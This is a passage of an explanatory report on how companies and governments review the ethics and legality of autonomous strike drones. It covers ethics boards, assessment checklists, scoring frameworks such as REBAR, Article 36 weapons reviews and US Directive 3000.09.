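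Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL who co-founded the American company Shield AI, has said in interviews that a human must always make the moral decision to use lethal force. That is stricter than US policy, which permits autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, another American maker, has argued that there is nothing morally superior about a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. He also thinks that elected governments, not company executives, should decide who gets weapons. On that view, a company reviewing its customers would need to do little more than confirm that the government approves, which is close to Kipurs's position.

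Auterion and the Berlin start-up Stark are harder to compare, because neither is well known for a detailed public statement of who must authorise an attack. Such a statement from Auterion would give less assurance on its own, because the firms that install its operating system, and their customers, would also have to keep the confirmation switched on. Stark makes the Virtus, which Sauer mentions alongside the HX-2 as a loitering munition that Germany is acquiring. The German army could therefore have two similar drones whose makers have explained their limits to very different degrees.

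None of these five companies is widely known to have an outside ethics board. A company could consult one privately, much as Helsing says it takes independent advice on difficult countries, but the public could not judge how independent that advice was.

### Axon's board and the taser drone

The American company Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an outside board in 2018 to advise it on AI. Its members included experts in law, technology and policing. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it.

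The board later spent about a year discussing a drone armed with a Taser. Axon had proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might let them avoid firing a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked on the safeguards a responsible trial would need.

On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to be installed in schools and other public places and linked to live surveillance cameras. Rick Smith, the chief executive, promised that humans would make every decision to use force. Within days, nine members of the company's ethics board resigned in protest, and Smith paused the project, saying that he had meant to start a conversation. Axon later set up a new advisory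 council.

Smith promised that a human would operate the drones, but this did not address the board's objection. The members had considered police officers using a drone in rare emergencies. Axon then announced drones stationed in school buildings under permanent surveillance. The weapon was much the same, but the concept of operations had changed almost completely, and so had the risks of misuse, error and constant monitoring.

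The resignations appear to have achieved more than the vote did. That is only a partial success for outside review, because members can resign only once and the threat of resigning works only if the public hears about it. The press was bound to notice a Taser drone for American schools but probably wouldn't notice a new setting in a military drone, and reviewers who had signed secrecy agreements couldn't explain why they had left.

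### Five tests for a company review

A review deserves more trust if the reviewers are independent, can stop a product and know how the customer will use it, if outsiders can read the result, and if the company repeats the review when the software changes. On the public evidence, Helsing's process does not fully meet any of these conditions, though it comes closer on some than on others.

The weakest point of a company's ethical review is its independence. The founders decide on difficult customers and also have a stake in the sales, while the staff who may challenge them depend on the company for their salaries. Companies usually pay outside members of ethics boards too, and IMD, a Swiss business school, asks whether those members will criticise the company that pays them. In trend's *KI im Krieg*, an interviewer asked the ethicist Benedikt Bussmann, who had moved from a university to the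 arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, whether he was a fig leaf. He said that Rheinmetall is not there to do ethics, which he does in academia, and that he would object if anyone claimed it had become an ethical company building ethical weapons.

More independent reviewers tend to have less power to refuse. IMD thinks that no business can give a veto to a board made up largely of outsiders, and Axon's board had no veto. IMD's *How organizations navigate AI ethics* describes mixed results for outside boards, including one that Google closed after a week because of a dispute over its members. Helsing's founders, by contrast, can stop a sale or a function whenever they like. A company could give outside advisers more influence without granting them a veto. For example, it could agree not to ship a disputed function for three months and to give its reasons publicly if it overrides them.

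Helsing may have better access to the concept of operations than an outside board would. Brünjes told Sifted that the company has people close to the front line who pass the latest information to its engineers. These people can learn how crews actually use the drone, including shortcuts that aren't in any manual. It isn't clear whether this knowledge reaches the people who review the product's ethics. Reviewers would need to see at least the permitted targets, the search area, the rule for what happens when the drone loses its link, and the number of drones per operator. An army may classify all of these.

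Even defence organisations can publish records of their ethics discussions. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) has an ethics advisory panel on AI, and *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) is public. It records suggestions that the ministry publish case studies with the trade-offs in each, and show who makes the decisions. Such minutes leave out a great deal, and the panel only advises. But Helsing's ethics page has no public equivalent, though it says the company's processes must be "transparent and standardised" and provide accountability both at the time and historically. If only insiders can see those processes, they make people accountable only to the company.

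Repeating the review matters because a drone can change quickly afterwards. Brünjes said that Ukraine requires updates every week or two and that engineers there change the system overnight. At one update a week, a committee that meets every three months would have about 13 new versions to review at each meeting. It couldn't examine them all in depth, but it wouldn't need to, because changes such as a fix to the motor control raise few ethical questions. The company could instead list the changes that require a new review before release, such as a lower threshold for reporting targets, a new target class, a different rule for a lost link or more drones per operator.

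Helsing's *Software-defined assurance* (2024) addresses the technical half of this problem. It proposes replacing one-off approval with a continuous loop, in which software records how it performs in use and updates go out only if they meet set requirements. The same records could show that a unit is using the drone in untested conditions. But the paper defines assurance as showing that a system meets performance and safety requirements. An update that lets one operator approve twice as many attacks could meet all of those requirements and still leave the operator too little time to look at each target.

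The ethics statement on Helsing's company page has the same wording in a March 2026 copy as in an earlier one, although the description of the company's work has changed. The earlier copy says Helsing transforms existing hardware, and the later one adds that it also deploys its own. There is nothing wrong with keeping the same principles, but a company that has started to build strike drones has new questions to answer, such as who may change the settings of a weapon it has already delivered.

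### Secrecy and less careful rivals

Companies often decline to answer questions about their reviews, citing secrecy. At the 2025 press day, journalists had to lock away their phones, and Sifted found that Helsing answered many questions with some version of "we can't disclose that". In a study of the autonomous weapons industry published in *AI*, Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) describe the market as "dominated by opaque actors". Veit says that no public policies or procedures show how such companies guarantee that they sell only to democracies.

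Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew how long a drone waits for a lost link, or what score triggers a target report, could use that to defeat it. That reason doesn't apply to how many proposed sales a company reviewed last year, how many it turned down, who sat on the review, or whether the founders overruled the reviewers. Naming the rejected countries might cause diplomatic trouble, but publishing only the number of rejections would not help an enemy defeat a drone.

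The other common reply is that if careful companies leave the field, less careful ones will replace them. Helsing writes that open societies that care about ethics can't leave the development of advanced defence technology to third parties. Quantum Systems argues that those who disregard the rules won't pause for ethical debate, and that a technological advantage lets democracies keep their principles.

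How good this argument is depends on whether someone else would really make the sale, and how much worse their product would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer would carry out 100 strikes with a careful company's drone and hit four wrong targets, while a rival's drone would hit six. If the careful company refuses and the customer has no other source, the four mistakes don't happen. If *p* is the chance that the rival steps in, the expected number of mistakes after a refusal is 6*p*, so refusing reduces mistakes when

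6*p* < 4, or *p* < 2/3.

The calculation leaves out the military benefit the other strikes might have, and that benefit could be decisive for a country under invasion. But it shows that the argument requires evidence about rivals and is weaker for advanced software, which few companies can supply, than for a simple drone that anyone can assemble.

The argument can also weaken the care that was supposed to justify staying. Helsing's product page cites adversaries "taking shortcuts" to explain why keeping a human in or on the loop takes conviction and technological leadership. Brünjes cited the same kind of adversary to explain why the company might one day have to give up human approval. Both statements could be sincere, but they lead to opposite instructions for the engineers. Helsing could reduce the uncertainty now, while it has time to deliberate, by stating who would decide that a war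 had become serious enough to drop human approval, and whether staff could object before the software update went out.

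## How are ethical principles turned into design requirements?

Engineers can build and test Simon Brünjes's rule that a drone must abort its attack when it loses contact. Most official principles for military AI are much vaguer. The US Department of Defense, for example, wants AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Someone has to turn these principles into design requirements for cameras, screens and time limits.

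The usual procedure resembles the safety analysis that engineers carry out for aircraft:

1. Describe the use. The team writes down who will use the drone, against what, where, and with what kind of link.
2. Identify the people affected, including those who have no say, such as civilians near the target and troops under the flight path.
3. List the harms and how each could come about.
4. Write requirements precise enough that two testers would agree on whether the drone had met them.
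5. Test the drone against each requirement, with a pass mark chosen beforehand.
6. Record the risk that remains and the name of the person who accepts it.

The first step matters because a list of harms for an operator with one drone doesn't cover the same operator with twenty. The published examples describe the first three steps in much more detail than the last three.

### Questions about a combat aircraft

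The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a European project to combine a crewed fighter with uncrewed "remote carriers". Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum on its ethics, which brings together officials, academics, campaigners and churches. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, by Azzano, Boria and colleagues, describes an assessment that a group of Airbus engineers organised themselves alongside the forum. The engineers identified eight main uses of AI and examined one, the software that detects, recognises and identifies targets. They used ALTAI, a list of questions for civilian and other AI from an expert group advising the European Commission.

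The engineers worked through two of ALTAI's seven headings, transparency and accountability, and found that around 90 per cent of the questions under them fully applied to target recognition. This figure shows how relevant the questions are and does not assess the aircraft itself. The five headings left for later include human oversight and technical robustness, which matter at least as much for software that picks out targets. The engineers had also not yet settled how an uncrewed aircraft should handle a lost data link.

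Azzano and colleagues call this an initial assessment and do not report any design changes or tests. They recommend that the developers of the recognition software answer the questions themselves, with help in interpreting them. This is sensible because the developers can change the software.

### What an operator's screen should show

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the sensor maker Hensoldt and another Fraunhofer institute, IOSB, goes further into design. It derives five principles from earlier lists: traceability, proportionality, governability, responsibility and reliability. It then applies them to three invented scenarios in which an officer makes the decision with advice from AI.

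In one scenario, a submarine's camera picks up an unfamiliar vessel. To show that the idea is feasible, the researchers ran classification software on a picture of a whaling ship. It gave 28 per cent to "training ship", which they treat as a rather civilian class, and 20 per cent to the military class "patrol boat". In their design, such a close result triggers an on-screen warning that a wrong choice could harm the submarine or civilians. The officer has to click to continue, and then sees a heat map of the parts of the image that led to each label. The map shows that the military label depends on the harpoon at the bow. The officer recognises a whaler and orders the submarine to dive out of its way.

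The design applies each principle through specific features. The uncertainty warning supports reliability, the heat map and a log of every click support traceability, and the officer's power to override the software supports governability. But the warning appears only because the software's confidence is low. If its confidence in "patrol boat" had been 90 per cent, the officer might have received a wrong label and no warning. The log would record the officer's clicks, but not whether the officer had understood the heat map.

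The third scenario is more troubling because the software supplies a legal conclusion as well as a label. An operator watching a divided city asks a chat assistant whether an enemy vehicle is an eligible target, and the assistant says no, because the vehicle has stopped beside a school. A second assistant later reports that an enemy convoy has become a valid target, and the operator verifies and approves it. Holbrook's participants often deferred to a robot that was answering at random, so this feature would need careful testing with operators. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB present schematic screens and report no user trial.

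The Ethical AI Demonstrator, an FCAS project, is a training application meant to let soldiers experience AI advice under realistic stress. According to an essay published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the demonstrator's planned confirmation dialogue would magnify the target, highlight what the software had recognised, show which sensor was decisive, and automatically check some rules of engagement. The dialogue was to be optional, which is a weakness because hurried operators are the most likely to skip it. The essay describes an exploratory, still experimental study and gives no results from soldiers.

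### Checklists for developers

ATRACT is a British research project on an unarmed drone that helps medics decide which battlefield casualties to treat first. *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, starts from the five AI principles of the UK Ministry of Defence and adds headings drawn largely from medical ethics, for a total of eight. The checklist has two stages, a short table and a detailed written audit.

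Some entries are definite design decisions. For example, the drone must not have a lethal autonomous mode, and medics must be able to reject its advice and repeat the assessment. Another entry is that a badly wounded civilian should come before a less seriously wounded allied soldier. This would be easy to test by showing the system two such casualties and seeing which it ranks first. Other entries, such as "mechanisms to ensure human operators have meaningful control", are so general that developers could claim almost any design satisfies them.

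The published checklist is a blank form, so it shows what the team committed to do, not what it found. It has no pass marks, and the team has to use field tests to define "success" and "failure". Lee and colleagues say the checklist isn't final and invite comments. A maker of strike drones couldn't copy the ban on a weapon mode, but it could ban a mode that attacks without confirmation.

In 2021, Australia's defence science agency published a more general tool, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, by Kate Devitt and three colleagues. It grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra with about a hundred people from the armed forces, government, industry and universities. The method groups the issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Developers begin with a checklist that covers the military context, the decisions the AI supports and the role of its operators. They then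 fill in a risk matrix, which lists the action planned against each risk and the person responsible for it. For riskier projects, the contractor must also write a legal and ethical assurance plan.

The method's most useful feature is that it names a person responsible for each risk, because a concern without an owner is easy to forget when a deadline approaches. But the method is guidance and didn't itself change any weapon. A case study later in 2021 applied it to an envisioned tactical command system. Applying it this way can reveal missing requirements, but operators had no finished system to test.

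### Measuring how hard an ethical problem is

None of these tools provides a way to compare two drones. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to develop one through a programme called ASIMOV, which aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Without a measure of difficulty, a drone that makes no mistakes over an empty desert would look better than one that makes a few in a town.

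DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software firm Kitware and the University of New South Wales. These organisations are building tests and simulations, not weapons. Another contractor, CoVar, received $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the outset that DARPA didn't know whether the programme's goal was "even possible".

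*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), from Kitware and several partners, is the most detailed public account of such a test. It breaks the Pentagon's five principles down into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. Each recorded item has a difficulty from 0 to 100. The sample scale for vehicle detection depends on rain, fog, altitude and time of day, and the easiest of these factors sets the difficulty, so a flight in thick fog at noon counts as easy. To pass, the drone has to detect the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it.

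This scale measures how hard the vehicle is to see. Fog doesn't make it harder to decide whether attacking the vehicle would be right, so a high "ethical" score would mostly reflect how well the system sees. A better scale is possible, because REBAR can also vary the number of bystanders and users can change the factors.

The way REBAR combines results has a stranger effect. When a drone passes an item, it receives that item's difficulty as its score. Items it fails drop out, and the lowest remaining score becomes the result for the group. A separate "confidence" figure gives the share of items passed. A worked example by Diller and colleagues has three items, with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80:

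| Run | Items passed | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 50 and 80 | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | 50 and 80 | 50 | about 67% |
| Average | | 40 | about 83% |

In the second run, the drone failed the easiest item and its score rose from 30 to 50. The failure shows in the confidence figure, so a careful reader would look at both numbers. But if all 135 items counted equally, a drone that always failed one of them would lose less than one percentage point of confidence, even if that item concerned the safety of bystanders.

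The team tested the framework by simulating a small drone that searches for equipment such as a mobile radar and reports it, without attacking. Diller and colleagues' method can score such a drone on individual attributes as well as on the five broad principles. Engineers could then trace a weak result to a particular kind of behaviour, which a single overall score might hide.

In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Lockheed Martin team including Wagner and the roboticist Ronald Arkin imagines a drone that finds an enemy convoy inside an approved attack zone, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The team scores the use of a weapon in two parts. A number covers the law, with 0 for an illegal use and 1 for one that a military lawyer considers minimally compliant. Optional letters mark conduct beyond the legal minimum,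 such as accepting a disadvantage to reduce civilian harm. It is wise to keep the two apart, so that honourable conduct elsewhere can't make up for an illegal attack. The team was still developing the method and reports no test results.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) has a simulated weapon weigh the protection of its own side against proportionality before it decides whether to fire. The test case assumes that the weapon already has reliable scores for both, but for a strike drone, scoring proportionality reliably from a camera image would be the hardest part of the problem.

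### The link fails and a car pulls up

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), by the European Defence Agency's TAID Working Group, includes a case study in which an operator is flying an armed drone towards enemy armoured personnel carriers. A colleague has just lost his link during the final approach, so she switches on autonomous engagement and confirms one vehicle as the target. Her video cuts out several hundred metres from the vehicle, earlier than she has ever seen, but the drone still hits it.

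The TAID Working Group lists civilians near the target among the people affected, and notes that nobody can abort the attack once the link is lost. People therefore have to decide beforehand what the drone will do, an approach the group calls "human-before-the-loop". Every designer of such a drone should also answer the group's question of whether the software, if it loses the target, looks for the same one or picks another.

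Suppose a brigade wants to use the arrangement "target chosen before the link is lost" against the tank at the edge of the wood. The operator confirms the tank, jamming cuts the link, and a family car pulls up beside it. With invented numbers, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | One drone at 220 km/h attacks a tank that the operator has confirmed on live video. A road runs past the tank. |
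| People affected | Civilians on the road, friendly troops under the flight path, and the operator |
| Hazard | The link fails after confirmation, and civilians come within 50 metres of the tank. |
| Requirement | If the link fails more than 5 seconds before impact, the drone breaks off. If it fails later, the drone continues, but turns away if it detects a person or civilian vehicle within 50 metres of the tank. It never picks a new target, and after breaking off it destroys itself over ground that planners have checked. |
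| Test | 300 early link failures, and 300 late ones in which dummies or remote-controlled cars appear while the drone can still turn away. Most runs are simulated, with live flights using inert warheads to check the simulator. |
| Pass mark | No failure to break off in the first 300 runs, and at most 20 failures to turn away in the second 300 |
| Remaining risk | About one attack in 1,000 goes ahead with civilians beside the tank because of this hazard. |
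| Accepted by | A named commander with authority over where and when the brigade uses the drone |

The two pass marks differ because breaking off when a timer runs out is simpler than spotting a child in poor light. No failures in 300 independent runs would give about 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent. Up to 20 failures would give at least the same confidence that it is below 10 per cent. Both statements hold only if the runs resemble real attacks, since tests with dummies on an open road reveal little about how the system would perform with people under trees.

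To estimate the remaining risk, suppose that the link fails in the last 5 seconds of 400 out of 1,000 attacks, and that the chance of civilians arriving is 0.1 per cent for each second. In the last 2 seconds the drone is too close to turn away. In the 3 seconds before that, it misses one arrival in ten. The expected number of attacks with civilians beside the tank is

attacks with a late link failure × chance of an arrival per second × (seconds too late to turn + miss rate × seconds in which it can turn),

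or 400 × 0.001 × (2 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.92.

Most of this risk comes from the last 2 seconds, when the drone can no longer react. Cutting the miss rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would therefore lower the figure only from 0.92 to about 0.81. The time limit matters much more. If the drone could fly for a full minute without a link, the same 400 failures would lead to 3.12 such attacks (400 × 0.001 × (2 + 0.1 × 58)). A commander could reduce the risk even more, without any change to the software, by waiting until the tank has left the road.

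The requirement also has a military drawback. At 220 km/h, a drone covers about 300 metres in 5 seconds, so the one in the European case study might well have broken off its attack and let the armoured vehicle reach her battalion. The commander who signs the record, rather than a programmer choosing a default value, should decide whether a longer limit is worth the extra danger to civilians. That signature doesn't replace the approvals a government may require before it fields the drone.

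### Paperwork or a record?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026) that attempts to put responsible AI into practice mostly concern legal compliance and risk "hollowing out" ethical thought. She sees responsibility as a relationship between people, in which those affected by force count as human beings and not as data points.

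In ATRACT's summary table, developers mark whether they have completed each section. A "yes" beside "Reliability" means that someone has dealt with the questions, but a busy manager could easily take it to mean that the drone is reliable. The lost-link record gives the risk per 1,000 attacks, but it doesn't address whether the brigade should carry out 1,000 attacks or whether cheap drones will tempt it to carry out 10,000.

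Defenders of checklists can reply that a written record lets other people find mistakes. The Airbus engineers published what they had covered, which is the only reason readers can see that they left human oversight for later. Critics who think 5 seconds is too long can dispute the number, but they can't examine a founder's unwritten judgement that a drone is acceptable.

This reply is convincing when the record makes specific claims, includes failures and goes to someone independent. It is weak when the record is only a ticked checklist in a classified file. Even a good record doesn't fully answer Schwarz, because the procedure starts by describing how someone will use the drone and so assumes that someone should. Before listing any hazards, a team could raise that question by requiring someone with the power to cancel the project to explain why it should go ahead.

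## What must a government check before it fields such a drone?

A government that buys a strike drone must do its own checks rather than rely on the manufacturer's. Lawyers must decide whether the armed forces may lawfully use the drone, engineers must test whether it works, and senior officials or ministers must decide whether to accept the remaining risks. Different offices usually make these decisions, sometimes months apart, so a report that a drone has "passed" means little without saying who passed it and for what use.

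### The legal answer depends on the plan

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every state party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers weapons a state buys as well as those it develops. Germany and the United Kingdom are parties to the Protocol. The United States isn't, but Pentagon policy also requires a legal review of new weapons.

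Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the type of weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users can't direct it at a specific military objective or can't limit its effects as the law requires. No treaty in force bans autonomous strike drones as such, and a small explosive warhead causes no unusual kind of injury. It is harder to establish that users can direct the drone, because the software under review does part of the aiming when a drone finds its own target. A rifle remains a lawful weapon even when a soldier shoots a civilian with it, because the soldier aimed it. Reviewers of a drone therefore have to ask whether a commander who uses it as planned could comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution.

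No lawyer can examine every possible misuse, and the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol limits the question to the weapon's normal or expected use. The answer therefore depends on the concept of operations. Suppose two armies want to use the same drone, running identical code, to attack tanks without an operator supervising it. One will use it for five minutes at a time over desert that patrols have found empty. The other will use it for forty minutes over a valley with farms and a main road. Lawyers could reasonably approve the desert plan and reject the valley plan.

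Lawyers can also attach conditions. They might allow unsupervised attacks on tanks only in areas closed to civilian traffic, and require an operator's confirmation everywhere else. These conditions take effect only if someone writes them into the orders of the unit that flies the drone or, better, into settings that the unit can't change.

An army could also get a drone approved too easily by describing its expected use too narrowly. Suppose it tells its lawyers that an operator will confirm every target, but crews can also select a mode in which the drone attacks unless someone objects. The lawyers may then never examine that mode, even though crews will turn to it once jamming has made too many attacks fail. It seems reasonable to treat every mode a crew can select as an expected use, since some crew will eventually select it.

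Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Article 36 doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews, and only a minority have said they carry them out regularly. Britain has published a description of its procedure, in which military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre examine each weapon, but it keeps the reviews confidential.

### What the maker has to supply

To judge whether users can direct a drone lawfully, reviewers need much more than a range and a hit rate.

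| What the lawyers need to know | What the maker should supply |
|---|---|
| Can users direct the drone at a military objective? | False matches and missed targets for each target class, by terrain, season, weather and height |
| Can users limit where and when it attacks? | Navigation error without satellites, and what the drone does at the edge of its area or the end of its time limit |
| Can users call off an attack? | The delay on the link, the last moment at which a command works, and the rule for a lost link |
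| Can users estimate the harm to civilians? | The reach of blast and fragments, the spread of impact points, and what happens to a drone that finds no target |
| Will the unit receive the drone that the lawyers reviewed? | The software version, every setting a user can change, and who can change it |

The manufacturer has most of this data, but it also has a motive to choose tests that its software will do well on. The buyer has its own duty under Article 36 and can't meet it by relying on the manufacturer's claims. It can learn a lot by running the software on pictures the manufacturer has never had. Suppose the software was trained mostly on footage from the Ukrainian steppe, and the buyer plans to defend the forests of Lithuania. The buyer couldn't use a false-match rate measured on the steppe to work out how often the drone will mistake a timber lorry for a rocket launcher in those forests.

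Companies may withhold their training pictures as trade secrets. The buyer can manage without the pictures if it knows what they leave out, such as snow or burnt-out hulls. The US Department of Defense goes somewhat further, requiring weapons with autonomous functions to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

### When an update calls for a new review

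The weekly or fortnightly updates that Simon Brünjes of Helsing described leave no time for a full legal review of each version. An update should go back to the lawyers if it affects an answer they gave. A retrained recognition model needs its errors measured again, and it should go back if those errors have grown or if it recognises a new class of target. A new rule for what the drone does when it loses its link should go back whatever the tests show, because it can change who decides on the attack.

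For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 requires a new review of a modified version if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive also calls for monitoring, because a change in the operating environment can make more testing necessary. For example, the software may become less accurate if an enemy starts hanging farm netting over tanks, even if no one has updated it.

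That list of triggers doesn't include the number of drones per operator. An army could go from two drones per operator to twenty without changing the algorithms, missions, environments or targets. The operator would then have a tenth of the time for each decision, which is reason enough for a new review.

"Substantially" also needs a numerical threshold. If each of ten updates raises the false-match rate by a tenth, the final rate is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. Engineers who compare each version only with the previous one could miss this increase because each step is small. The directive's wording avoids this problem because the baseline for a modified weapon is the version that officials approved.

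An army can check in minutes whether an update makes more recognition errors than the version the lawyers reviewed. Suppose the reviewed version mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks, and the army keeps 1,000 pictures of such vehicles that the maker has never seen. Unchanged software would produce about 10 false matches, so the army could hold back any update that produces 16 or more. This rule would stop about one in twenty harmless updates by chance, and it would catch an update that doubled the error rate about 84 per cent of the time. The army would have to replace the pictures now and then. The test covers only recognition, so it would not detect, for example, that a new screen layout hides the ambulance beside a tank.

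Recent American rules for weapons that shoot down drones show how far a government may go to speed up such checks. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an instruction on these weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

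The memo doesn't cover strike drones. Its ten-day deadline could be long enough for one if the maker had already supplied everything in the table, since the ten days start only when the information arrives. But an interceptor that mistakes its target usually hits another flying object, while a strike drone may hit a family car. Officials who copied the deadline would therefore need to be stricter about what counts as complete information.

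Someone in government also has to know that an update exists. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs US agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a valuable safeguard for a drone whose maker can send it new software over the air. A general Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, also requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. That review may catch a bug, but code that works as its programmer intended can still change the use that the lawyers approved.

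### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 directive first requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that the people who command or operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't quantify "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each strike. A commander who releases a drone over an empty valley may have exercised enough judgement before launch.

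The directive has a special approval procedure for weapons that select and attack targets without an operator, which would hardly be necessary if a human in the loop were required. Pentagon statements have sometimes suggested that one is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". A Pentagon official described the policy more accurately around its release in 2023, telling Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

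Some of the directive's other requirements are stricter than the phrase about judgement. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its link can't get that input, so it must end the attack. In Tan's case of the scattered tanks, this would stop a drone from following them, provided that somebody had set a boundary. The operator's screen must also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

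Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at each of two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Early approval is useful because the design is still cheap to change. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

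Four groups of weapons don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers

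These weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The exemptions for defensive weapons make sense, because a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond and the targets are mostly missiles and drones. But the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could be read broadly. If a strike drone escorts a supply robot and attacks any approaching armoured vehicle unless a supervisor objects, its developers could argue that they don't need senior approval.

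### Which of the four arrangements need senior approval

The approval rules apply to a weapon rather than to a single mission, so the table assumes a drone that can work in only one of the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Likely US category | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator confirms | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Target chosen before the link is lost | Semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target | No |
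| Attack unless stopped | Autonomous with a supervisor | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |
| Release into an area | Autonomous | Yes, unless officials accept that a person selected a "specific target group" |

A drone may let its operator choose among several modes. The directive requires senior approval for weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes", so a drone with even one autonomous mode needs that approval, even if the brigade that buys it plans to confirm every target. This rule is sensible because an operator can switch modes in seconds, far too quickly for a senior review to take place first.

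The exemption's wording would matter for a drone like the HX-2, whose maker, Helsing, could reportedly let the software make the engagement decision but chooses not to. The exemption covers weapons without any mode in which they are "intended" to function autonomously. If Helsing leaves that mode out of the product, an American buyer could probably treat the drone as semi-autonomous. If the mode is present but locked, the answer is less clear, because its inclusion suggests that someone intended it to be used. An update that unlocked it would still require senior approval, because the directive covers modifications that make an existing weapon autonomous.

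Much therefore depends on how officials classify a drone before any under secretary is told about it. The directive calls for them to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. An inspector checking whether the policy works should read those records first.

The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines and manually guided munitions, such as those steered over a wire. A drone that a pilot flies into a tank over a fibre-optic cable seems to fit that description. Software that recommends targets but is not part of a weapon also seems to fall outside the directive, although it may influence more strikes than any single drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee wants the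 directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Either change would bring a program like Helsing's Altra much closer to the scrutiny that the drone gets.

### New doctrine, an old directive

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, sets out how US forces choose what to attack. It doesn't change who must approve a weapon. Its new chapter on the future says that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for complying with the law whatever automated tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide any.

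A doctrine chapter about the future doesn't authorise anyone to field a weapon, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But doctrine affects what commanders ask for and how staff write a concept of operations, so it can change how a weapon is expected to be used before anyone changes the approval rules. The public can't follow these changes closely because the most recent public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018.

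The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making systems reliable and controllable. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the senior reviews count as an unnecessary barrier.

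That uncertainty worried Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who wrote to Hegseth a week later. He argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases to US forces. An adversary could then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. This argument matters even to people with no sympathy for arms control, because a general who cares only about American power would also want to know how easily an enemy can deceive the drone.

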